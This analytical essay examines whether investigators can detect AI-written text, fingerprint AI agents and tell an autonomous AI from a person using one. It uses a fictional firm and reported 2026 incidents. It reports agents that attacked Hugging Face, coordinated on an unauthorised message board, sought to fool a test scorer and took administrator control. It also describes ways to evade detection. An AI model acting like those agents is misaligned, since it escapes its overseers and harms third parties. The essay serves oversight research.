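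A classifier can become very unreliable as it ages. OpenAI trained the original version of the RoBERTa classifier to recognise text from GPT-2. When Jabarian and Imas tested it on ordinary human writing, it labelled almost everything as AI.

### The August 2026 audit

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable about two of the same products. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash then produced three versions of each. It improved the abstract's prose twice, once without the article and once with it, and for the third version it was given only the article and wrote a new abstract. Finally, a commercial tool rewrote the texts to make them look human.

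| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Recent abstracts, polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Recent abstracts, written anew by AI | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions of recent abstracts, after the rewriting tool | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Karr and colleagues call the numbers in the second row flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody knows whether those recent abstracts were free of AI help. Pangram, which had no false positives in the earlier test, looks much worse here, but the abstracts it flagged may have involved AI.

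I would not be a fair reading to treat most of these flags as errors.

Most of the flagged abstracts probably reflect real AI help. The same detectors flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, including 74 in theology, yet Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and only 2.1% of recent chemistry ones. If theologians' style caused false alarms, the detectors should have flagged some of the older theology abstracts too. Independent evidence also suggests that AI help is common in academic writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) bases its conclusion on the excess of words that language models favour.

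Other possible explanations are that scholars picked up AI-like phrases from what they read and that Pangram's developers trained it on some of the older abstracts. To find out, researchers would need recent texts by people they had watched write without AI. This will become a general problem for detection research, because text from before 2022 is the only large supply that is certainly human, and current writing resembles it less every year.

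The rewriting results are also hard to generalise. Pangram withstood one tool in 2025 and failed against another in 2026. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports an October 2026 comparison that included a tool with the same name as the one in the audit. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average probability of only 0.13 of being human-written. The texts, settings and detectors differed, so neither result reliably predicts what will happen in another case.

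Disguising AI text can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues found that each of 11 commercial tools for doing this changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. An electricity trader could lose a lot of money if a tool altered the price in a contract.

### What detectors respond to

Some AI text looks human to detectors even when nobody has disguised it. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text from the internet and other sources, then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the first sentences of 256 human passages to continue. The base model's text received an average probability of being human-written of 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram.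 The assistant version's text averaged 30.3% on GPTZero and 17.1% on Pangram.

The researchers conclude that the detectors mostly recognise traces of assistant training rather than a general property of machine writing. This fits the theory, since a model trained only to continue human text should write more like a human. A small base model follows instructions too poorly to run Northmere, but the result still means that a "human" verdict is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, even when nobody has tried to fool the detector.

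Shill and Nandi found a similar pattern when they tested nine open detectors on two collections of English text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, but had an AUROC of only 0.43 for MPT, an older model. For eight of the nine detectors, which AI model wrote the text affected performance more than any alteration to the text did.

Shill and Nandi's main experiment concerned a flaw in how researchers test robustness. Most studies alter AI text and compare it with untouched human text, although formatting and grammar tools routinely alter human text too. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into AI text alone, the AUROC of a simple predictability test appeared to rise from 0.75 to nearly 1. When they also altered the human text in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.58. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents, the test flagged 98% of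 the altered human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in the other.

Removing the invisible characters fixed this completely, so investigators should clean every text before testing it. Cleaning could not undo changes in wording. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of AI texts that Binoculars detected fell from 74% to 30%. They did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and their texts dated from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not apply to current products.

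Short texts caused further errors. When the researchers cut human texts to 50 words, the classifier RADAR flagged 61% of them as AI-written. A resident's comment on a planning application might be that short.

In the test closest to lobbying letters, Wang and colleagues compared each of 92 passages from US federal agencies with an AI rewrite of the same content. On rewrites by models from 2026, two predictability tests had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. They tended to rate the officials' writing as more AI-like than the AI's. The researchers also asked Jev, a general-purpose AI model, who had produced each text. It had an AUROC of 0.94 across all the rewrites, but it called 24% of the human originals AI. Some of the originals dated from 2026 and might have been written with AI, so a few of these apparent errors might be correct.

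### How common AI-written text has become

Researchers can estimate how much text is AI-written more reliably than they can judge a single document, because they can correct a total for known error rates. Suppose a detector flags 8% of human pages and 88% of AI pages, and it flags 24% of web pages overall. The true share of AI pages is then (24 − 8) / (88 − 8), or 20%. The correction doesn't show which flagged pages humans wrote.

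*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include those of most small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. Government and university sites also had much less AI text than commercial ones.

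News organisations use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled roughly 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated, and disclosure was rare. If newspapers have followed the rest of the web, the share is probably higher now.

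For political press releases, the evidence is less direct. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracks the em dash, which language models are known for using. The share of congressional press releases with at least one em dash in ordinary prose rose from about 13% to 24.8%, with most of the change in 2025. Among 262 offices with enough releases to compare, about three-quarters used it more often than before. This suggests growing AI use, but the study did not fully meet the standard of evidence its researchers had set in advance. Em dashes also can't be used to identify which releases AI wrote, since many people use them too.

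Northmere's website, press releases and letters would therefore be unremarkable if a detector correctly flagged them.

### Who worded a text and who decided to send it

A correct positive result shows that a language model supplied at least some of the wording, but not who chose the message or decided to send it. Karr and colleagues describe one writer who works out the argument and asks AI to improve the language, and another who has AI produce the whole draft. Detectors often flag both writers' texts. Similarly, Pangram's "mixed" label in the newspaper audit cannot show what AI contributed to an article.

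Even if investigators knew for certain that a model had written every one of the investor's emails, they would not know whether he was an AI. He could be one, as in Northmere's case, but he could also be a busy man who dictates a few words to an assistant program, or a foreigner who is embarrassed by his English. The test result would be the same in all three cases, though only the first involves AI direction. Northmere's director writes her own letters, so a correct negative result on them would not rule out AI direction either.

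Text detection is more useful for checking a specific claim. If the investor told Northmere's bank that he typed every email himself, a reliable positive would show that he had lied, and the bank could ask why. Investigators could also compare a sender's older and newer messages, so they wouldn't have to assume that he writes like the average person. A sudden change might show when a model started writing the messages. For most firms, though, that would just be when someone subscribed to an AI writing tool.

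## Can behaviour link separate entities to one model?

An AI that does more than write emails leaves other kinds of evidence. If Northmere's investor logs in to a power exchange to place trades, the exchange can record how it uses the site. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern of timing and actions distinctive enough to identify what produced it. If the exchange found the same fingerprint in the accounts of five other traders that claimed to be independent, investigators might suspect that one AI ran all six. That suspicion would be sound only if the fingerprint reliably identified the model and a shared model were good evidence of a shared controller.

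### What an agent leaves behind on a website

An AI agent that browses the web consists mainly of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools such as a browser and turns its outputs into actions. If the model outputs an instruction to press "Submit", the harness determines whether a pointer moves across the screen or software triggers the button directly. Both parts therefore affect what the website records.

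When a browser sets up an encrypted connection to a website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and each later request carries headers that describe the browser and its language. Automated software often gets these details wrong. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had combinations of headers that no ordinary browser would produce. The website can also record when each request arrives, and a script on the page can record clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pointer movements to the millisecond.

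Today's AI agents move the pointer and type differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that the pointers of all seven agents they tested jumped straight to the target, whereas people moved theirs continuously. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome usually filled a whole text field at once. When the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

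Researchers turn these recordings into a fingerprint in four steps:

1. They summarise each session as a list of numbers, such as the average pause between clicks and the share of the page scrolled.
2. They collect many sessions from known agents and label each one with its source.
3. They train a set of decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions about the numbers.
4. For a new session, the trees together give every known candidate a probability, and the classifier picks the highest.

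A simple decision tree might first check whether the pointer moved between clicks. If it did, the visitor is probably human. If not, the next check could be how long the visitor held each key. About 53 milliseconds would suggest Manus, an agent from Meta, and 10 or 11 milliseconds would suggest Browser Use or Skyvern, both open-source agents. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, which the page records as an extra change, so counting changes would help to tell those two apart.

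### Recognising agents on a test site

*FP-Agent* used a website built for the study, with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and posting on a forum. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and 56 students did each task three times. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest. Classifiers that used only behaviour had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.999. Those that used only browser and computer details averaged 0.82, because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same machine.

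The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details brought the score back to at least 0.93. But those details mostly reflected the few computers the agents ran on, so they might not help identify an agent running on a different one.

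The researchers also tried the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. These controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, while *FP-Agent* detected all seven agents. However, *FP-Agent* had an advantage because it had trained on the same agents on the same site. Cloudflare's free controls are also aimed mainly at crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk), and its paid products might have done better.

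Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each. The pages had unusual features, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. They compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Encryption details | 77% |
| Request headers | 82% |
| Timing of requests | 86% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
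| All four | 100% |

The 100% results cover the agents and people but not the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour. The crawlers were easy to recognise from their connections alone. With no errors in 210 sessions, the true error rate on this site could still be as high as 1.4%, and it could be much higher on another site. All the people used the researchers' laptop, so the classifiers that relied on connection details may have learned to recognise the laptop rather than its users. That can't explain the perfect score achieved using behaviour alone.

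Three of the six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier separated them perfectly, so it must have been detecting differences in their harnesses. The other three ran on different models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but their connections looked so similar that the classifiers using encryption details or headers never correctly identified the agent running Google's model. Six traders with different fingerprints could therefore still share a model, and traders with the same fingerprint might share only a harness.

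### Identifying the model itself

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same harness to isolate the model's effect on behaviour. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions with Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script summarised each session in 41 numbers. The most useful described timing, such as how long the model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

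The paper's headline F1 of 96% is for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average across all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks. That is about ten times better than guessing, but it depended heavily on testing the classifier under the same conditions it was trained in.

| Difference between training and testing | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
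| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| None | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| Different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| None, after training on both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

Changing the harness reduced the classifier's accuracy to roughly chance. Training on both harnesses restored most of it, which helps if investigators know which harnesses to expect. But anyone who can program can write a new harness, and a power exchange would have no labelled sessions from a harness that a controller had built for itself.

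Short sessions are also hard to identify. Average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An AI that traded through the exchange's website every day would soon produce enough events, but one that left the trading to Northmere's staff would produce none.

### When the model is not on file

The results so far are for closed-set identification, which means choosing among known candidates. In open-set identification, the classifier must also recognise when the source is none of them. Investigators of AI fronts would usually face the open-set problem, because a hidden AI might be an internal model that its developer never released or an open model that someone had retrained.

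A closed-set classifier has to choose one of its candidates even if none is right. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a classifier trained to tell AI image generators apart was run on 10,000 real photographs and assigned, on average, 89% of its probability to one generator, FLUX.2. A classifier for browsing agents could similarly attribute a hidden AI's sessions to an innocent developer's model with high confidence.

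Lugoloobi and colleagues measured open-set performance by leaving one model out of the training data and checking whether the classifier rated that model's sessions as less familiar than the others. Most AUROCs were only modestly above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had trained on.

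An AUROC of 0.60 is too low for much practical use. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions from known models would catch only 2.5% of sessions from an unknown model. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, such a threshold would catch only 18%.

Adding a suspected model to the file is easy once investigators can run it. Lugoloobi and colleagues came close to full accuracy with less than a third of their training sessions, and retraining took about three seconds. But if the model is unreleased, someone would first have to suspect it, and investigators would then need its developer's cooperation.

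Investigators also need to specify whether a match identifies a family of models, one version or a particular online service, because evidence for one does not prove the others (*Who Is Behind the Harness?*, 2026). The same paper cites work in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, so a match may be a deliberate false lead.

### Habits of wording and choice

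Some habits survive a change of harness much better than clicks do. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, studied AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They set up decoy services that required an intruder to write something before proceeding, such as a note justifying a system change. Their classifier compared short letter sequences in this text with those in samples from 15 known models.

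The classifier identified the right model from writing alone in 36% to 54% of attacks, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers tested it on a harness it had not trained on, accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. This suggests that the wording came mainly from the model.

Many agents also gave their model's name when a form asked for it, which raised overall accuracy to between 90% and 92%. A hidden AI would be unlikely to do this. In a test with six models, instructions to give a false name cut the accuracy of the declared names from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of identification from writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

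Ordinary chat answers are even more distinctive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from five leading models of the time, and it correctly identified which model had written 97.1% of new answers. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the text. Unlike the text detectors discussed earlier, this classifier identifies which AI wrote a text that is already assumed to be AI-written.

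The classifiers had more trouble separating models in the same family, with 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. They could barely tell apart texts that one model had written under different randomness settings. Style therefore seems to depend mostly on the model rather than on how a customer configures it. This helps to identify the model, but two unrelated customers using the same model may produce very similar text.

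Models also have favourite answers to questions that have no right answer. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked models 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. One such question separates only some of the models, but ten carefully chosen questions identified the right model among 25 with 99% accuracy. In tests with seven models in four agents, accuracy was 99.7% after 30 answers.

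That makes *CAPTA* the most promising of these methods for investigators who can get the AI to answer questions. The researchers presented the questions as a verification step on a website, like the puzzles many sites use to keep out bots. A power exchange could do the same when traders log in. But human traders would also answer questions such as what their favourite colour is, so the exchange would need a reliable way to recognise answers that matched none of the models it could identify.

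### Shared mistakes

An outsider who can't watch a firm's sessions may still see its decisions. Shared mistakes should be better evidence of a shared model than shared good decisions, because competent traders often reach the same right answer independently. If six traders all expected a cold week that never came and lost money on the same contracts, investigators could reasonably ask whether they had used the same forecast.

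Shared mistakes are limited evidence that two entities use the same model, because different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

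The pattern extends to forecasting, which is closer to what a trader does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Shared mistakes may therefore help to distinguish firms that rely on AI from firms that use independent human judgement. They are much weaker evidence that two firms use the same model, unless the wrong answers match almost every time. Kim and colleagues found that models sold by Google and by another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but a match that close would justify looking for one.

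Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used AI to screen job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters might have rejected them too. But an investigator who saw 20 firms reject the same people might suspect a secret blacklist, even though the firms had never communicated and mostly used different models.

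### What cartel screens look for

Competition authorities have long faced a similar problem. When rival firms' prices move together, the firms may have a secret agreement, or they may be responding to the same costs. Authorities use statistical screens to decide which markets to examine more closely.

One common screen examines bids for a contract. Firms that rig a tender often decide in advance who will win, and the others submit bids meant to lose. The losers don't need to work out their real costs, so their bids tend to cluster just above the winner's. Two invented tenders with the same average bid show how rigged bids differ from competitive ones.

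| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bids, in thousands of dollars | 88, 95, 103, 114 | 96, 101, 101, 102 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average bid | 11% | 3% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids, divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids | 0.7 | 8.7 |

AI could produce the low variation without any agreement between firms. Suppose each firm's cost estimate is typically off by 10%. The typical difference between two firms' estimates is then 10% × √(2 × (1 − r)), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The difference is 12.6% at a correlation of 0.2, as among human forecasters, and 6.8% at the 0.77 measured for the three AI models. If cost estimates behave like those forecasts, independent firms that switched to AI would bid about half as far apart as before, and a screen calibrated on human bidders would raise more false alarms.

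A shared model does less to explain the large gap between the winning bid and the losing ones, because similar estimates should bring all the bids together, including the lowest. One gap could be luck, but a series of them in which the firms took turns winning would be suspicious. Even then there could be an innocent reason, since a firm busy with its last contract may bid high for the next one.

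US courts generally don't infer an illegal agreement from parallel prices alone. They look for additional evidence, such as a firm acting against its own interest in a way that makes sense only if its rivals have agreed to do the same. Investigators of AI fronts would need a similar standard, but they would also have to show common control, which a successful cartel case doesn't establish because firms that coordinate may still have separate owners.

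### Same model or same controller?

The main objection to linking firms by their behaviour is that thousands of unrelated firms use the same few models, so they may write, forecast and trade alike without having a common controller. This objection would apply even if fingerprinting identified every model correctly.

Suppose four models have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. The chance that two unrelated AI-using firms share a model is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. If firms with a common controller always share a model, finding a match multiplies the odds of common control by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 300. By contrast, if only one in 100,000 unrelated pairs shared a payment card, finding a shared card could multiply the odds by up to 100,000.

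A match among six firms is stronger evidence. Six unrelated firms would all use the same model about 0.5% of the time, so the match could multiply the odds that the firms are linked by about 200. But this holds only if the firms chose their models independently and investigators had some other reason to pick those six. Power traders, for example, may all buy from the same specialist supplier. And if investigators searched 2 million AI-using firms for six that matched, they would find 800,000 on the most popular model alone.

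Finding that firms use different models also would not show that they are independent, because one controller could run each firm on a different model.

Investigators could start to distinguish a shared controller from a shared model by comparing the six traders with other firms that use the same model and harness for similar work. If those firms behave just as much alike, the resemblance among the six is no evidence of common control. Changes over time would be especially useful, because a model update may change the behaviour of all the developer's customers at once. If only the six traders changed course on the same afternoon, with no public news to explain it, a common decision would be more likely.

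Shared use of private information would be stronger evidence still. If Northmere learned in confidence that a power station was about to close, and the other five traders acted on it before the announcement, sharing a model would not explain how they knew. With a supplier's help, investigators could test for this by giving Northmere alone a harmless but distinctive piece of information and watching whether the others reacted. They would have to rule out ordinary leaks, including a software supplier mixing up its customers' data.

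If one firm repeatedly gave up profit to help another without any contract between them, that would also be evidence that one model directs both. Sharing a software supplier would not normally explain it, because a supplier's customers have no general reason to subsidise one another. A parent company might have reason to subsidise its subsidiary, so investigators would also have to check ownership records.

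The model developer's records could be the most direct evidence. They might show that all six traders used the same account or the same set of instructions. But an account could belong to a reseller with thousands of customers, so investigators would need to see the instructions as well as the billing records.

Several copies of one misaligned model could also pursue the same aim without a central controller. Each might run its own firm and help the others because it expected them to do the same. The AI campaigners in Orlando and colleagues' simulation did something similar, although humans had set their goal. Such firms might share no money, accounts or messages, so a behavioural fingerprint could be one of the few signs linking them. However, thousands of innocent firms using the same model would have the same fingerprint.

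## Can investigators tell an AI acting alone from a person using AI?

Even if the power exchange proved that one AI was trading for Northmere and the five other firms, investigators would still have to find out whether a person was telling it what to do. Researchers faced the same question about tens of thousands of AI agents in early 2026, after Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened in late January. Within days its agents had founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as evidence that the agents were acting on their own, while others suspected that the agents' owners had told them what to write.

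### Posting times on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used post times to try to tell whether Moltbook's agents were acting alone or on their owners' instructions. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. Each time, the agent reads the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner might tell it to post at any moment.

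Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squares of those differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.71, and dividing by 4 gives 0.18. An account that posts in a burst and then goes quiet scores much higher.

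| Hours between posts | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 1, 22.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Li classified the 15.3% of these with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

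Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos. None was clearly regular, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts. Regular accounts were rare, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

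### Problems with the shutdown test

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so Li checked the method mainly against what happened after a security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site reopened on 3 February, the agents' old logins no longer worked, and owners had to reconnect them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that human-prompted accounts had returned first.

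The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% reported elsewhere, and Li writes in another passage that the agents running on a schedule came back before the human operators did. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline.

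A more basic problem is that every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. The accounts that returned first were therefore those with the most attentive owners, whether a person or the AI had been deciding what to post.

The shutdown could also have made regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps before the shutdown and ten after it. One 68-hour gap in the middle would raise its coefficient from 0 to about 1.9, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. The accounts that posted soonest after the restart had probably been active before the shutdown, so this error would have affected them most, and it might explain much of the result.

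### What a schedule can and can't reveal

Even without a shutdown, an autonomous agent can easily miss Li's cut-off, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If each decision to post is independent and has probability *p*, the agent's coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups scores 0.71 and lands in the middle group. Only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their wake-ups score below 0.5.

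*Autoreflection* (2026), which replies to Li, lists other mechanical reasons for irregular posts. Another user may mention the agent and trigger it early, the forum may limit how fast it can post, or the owner's laptop may shut down. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. The researchers caused those irregularities only by keeping the software running.

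Li's other signals did not support the timing signal either. One was based on promotional language and similar features in the posts, and another on the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Each had an association with timing of just 0.04, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li suggests that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the associations could also be this weak because some of the signals do not measure human involvement at all.

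Regular timing can establish that software is posting, since no person posts on the exact half-hour day and night for a week. It can't establish that an AI is directing the activity, because people decide what many scheduled agents do. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which Moltbook owners set out their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "promote my cryptocurrency" in such a file once and never touch the agent again. The agent would then post on a perfectly regular schedule, but in pursuit of a goal its owner chose. *Autoreflection* therefore goes too far in arguing that regular timing, unlike irregular timing, can settle whether an AI is acting alone.

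Li's analysis of comments shows the difficulty. Four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script, which is plausible. But the 12-second gaps are machine-like timing, which Li had treated as a sign of autonomy in posts.

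The clearest evidence of human involvement came from Moltbook's own database, which researchers at the security company Wiz found unprotected. It showed that the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Unlike Li, investigators of Northmere would not know what timing to expect if its investor were an AI, because the investor has no published schedule.

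### The Hugging Face intrusion

A security incident in July 2026 was a harder test because the victim did not know who was responsible. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments, and it thought the agents' software resembled a harness for security research.

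Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or one with downloadable weights. A model fingerprint would probably not have helped, because the main model turned out to be an internal OpenAI prototype, and nobody outside the company would have had samples of its behaviour.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked many of the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers.

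OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff linked it to an internal test of the models' hacking abilities but at that stage saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

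The connection emerged on 20 July from three matches:

- *Credentials*: OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.
- *A server name*: Hugging Face had come across the name of an internal OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- *An outside account*: The agents had stored their files in somebody else's account at another company. Hugging Face had found the same account.

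The credentials alone left some doubt, because two attackers can hold the same stolen password and some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet. OpenAI's report says only that they made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name was more specific because it pointed to one company's equipment. An attacker could have planted it to frame OpenAI, but then OpenAI would probably not have found matching records of its own agents' activity. Together the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

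An operator's records can settle who was responsible for an attack only if somebody thinks to check them. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not suspect its agents of that month's attack on Hugging Face, although it had records of agents breaking its rules before the attack began. On 27 June, its staff had traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server, so staff took the server offline. Tests resumed two days later.

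### Who decided to attack?

Knowing whose models had carried out the attack did not show whether an OpenAI employee had ordered it. To find out, investigators needed to know how the agents had reached their decisions. Hugging Face tried to infer the agents' purpose from their actions. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

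Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had much better evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after meeting on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seemed to be looking mainly for ways to fool the automated scorer, not for the solutions. Hugging Face's guess was reasonable but partly wrong about the motive.

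The transcripts are strong evidence that the agents chose the target. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking exercises, and in their reasoning they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside that task. But the agents still had a human principal. OpenAI had set their original goal and, although it temporarily lost track of what they were doing, could shut them down once it noticed.

An earlier attack looked similar but had people in charge. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A victim of either attack might have seen thousands of rapid, automated actions. As with the retailer that lets an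 AI set its prices, the share of work an AI does is a poor guide to whether it is in charge.

### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

The three researchers took no payment and stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. But they relied on the company they were investigating to supply the transcripts, and it could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's admission that its models were responsible is easy to believe because it was embarrassing. Its claim that nobody had ordered the attack deserves more scrutiny, because an ordered attack would have been far worse for the company.

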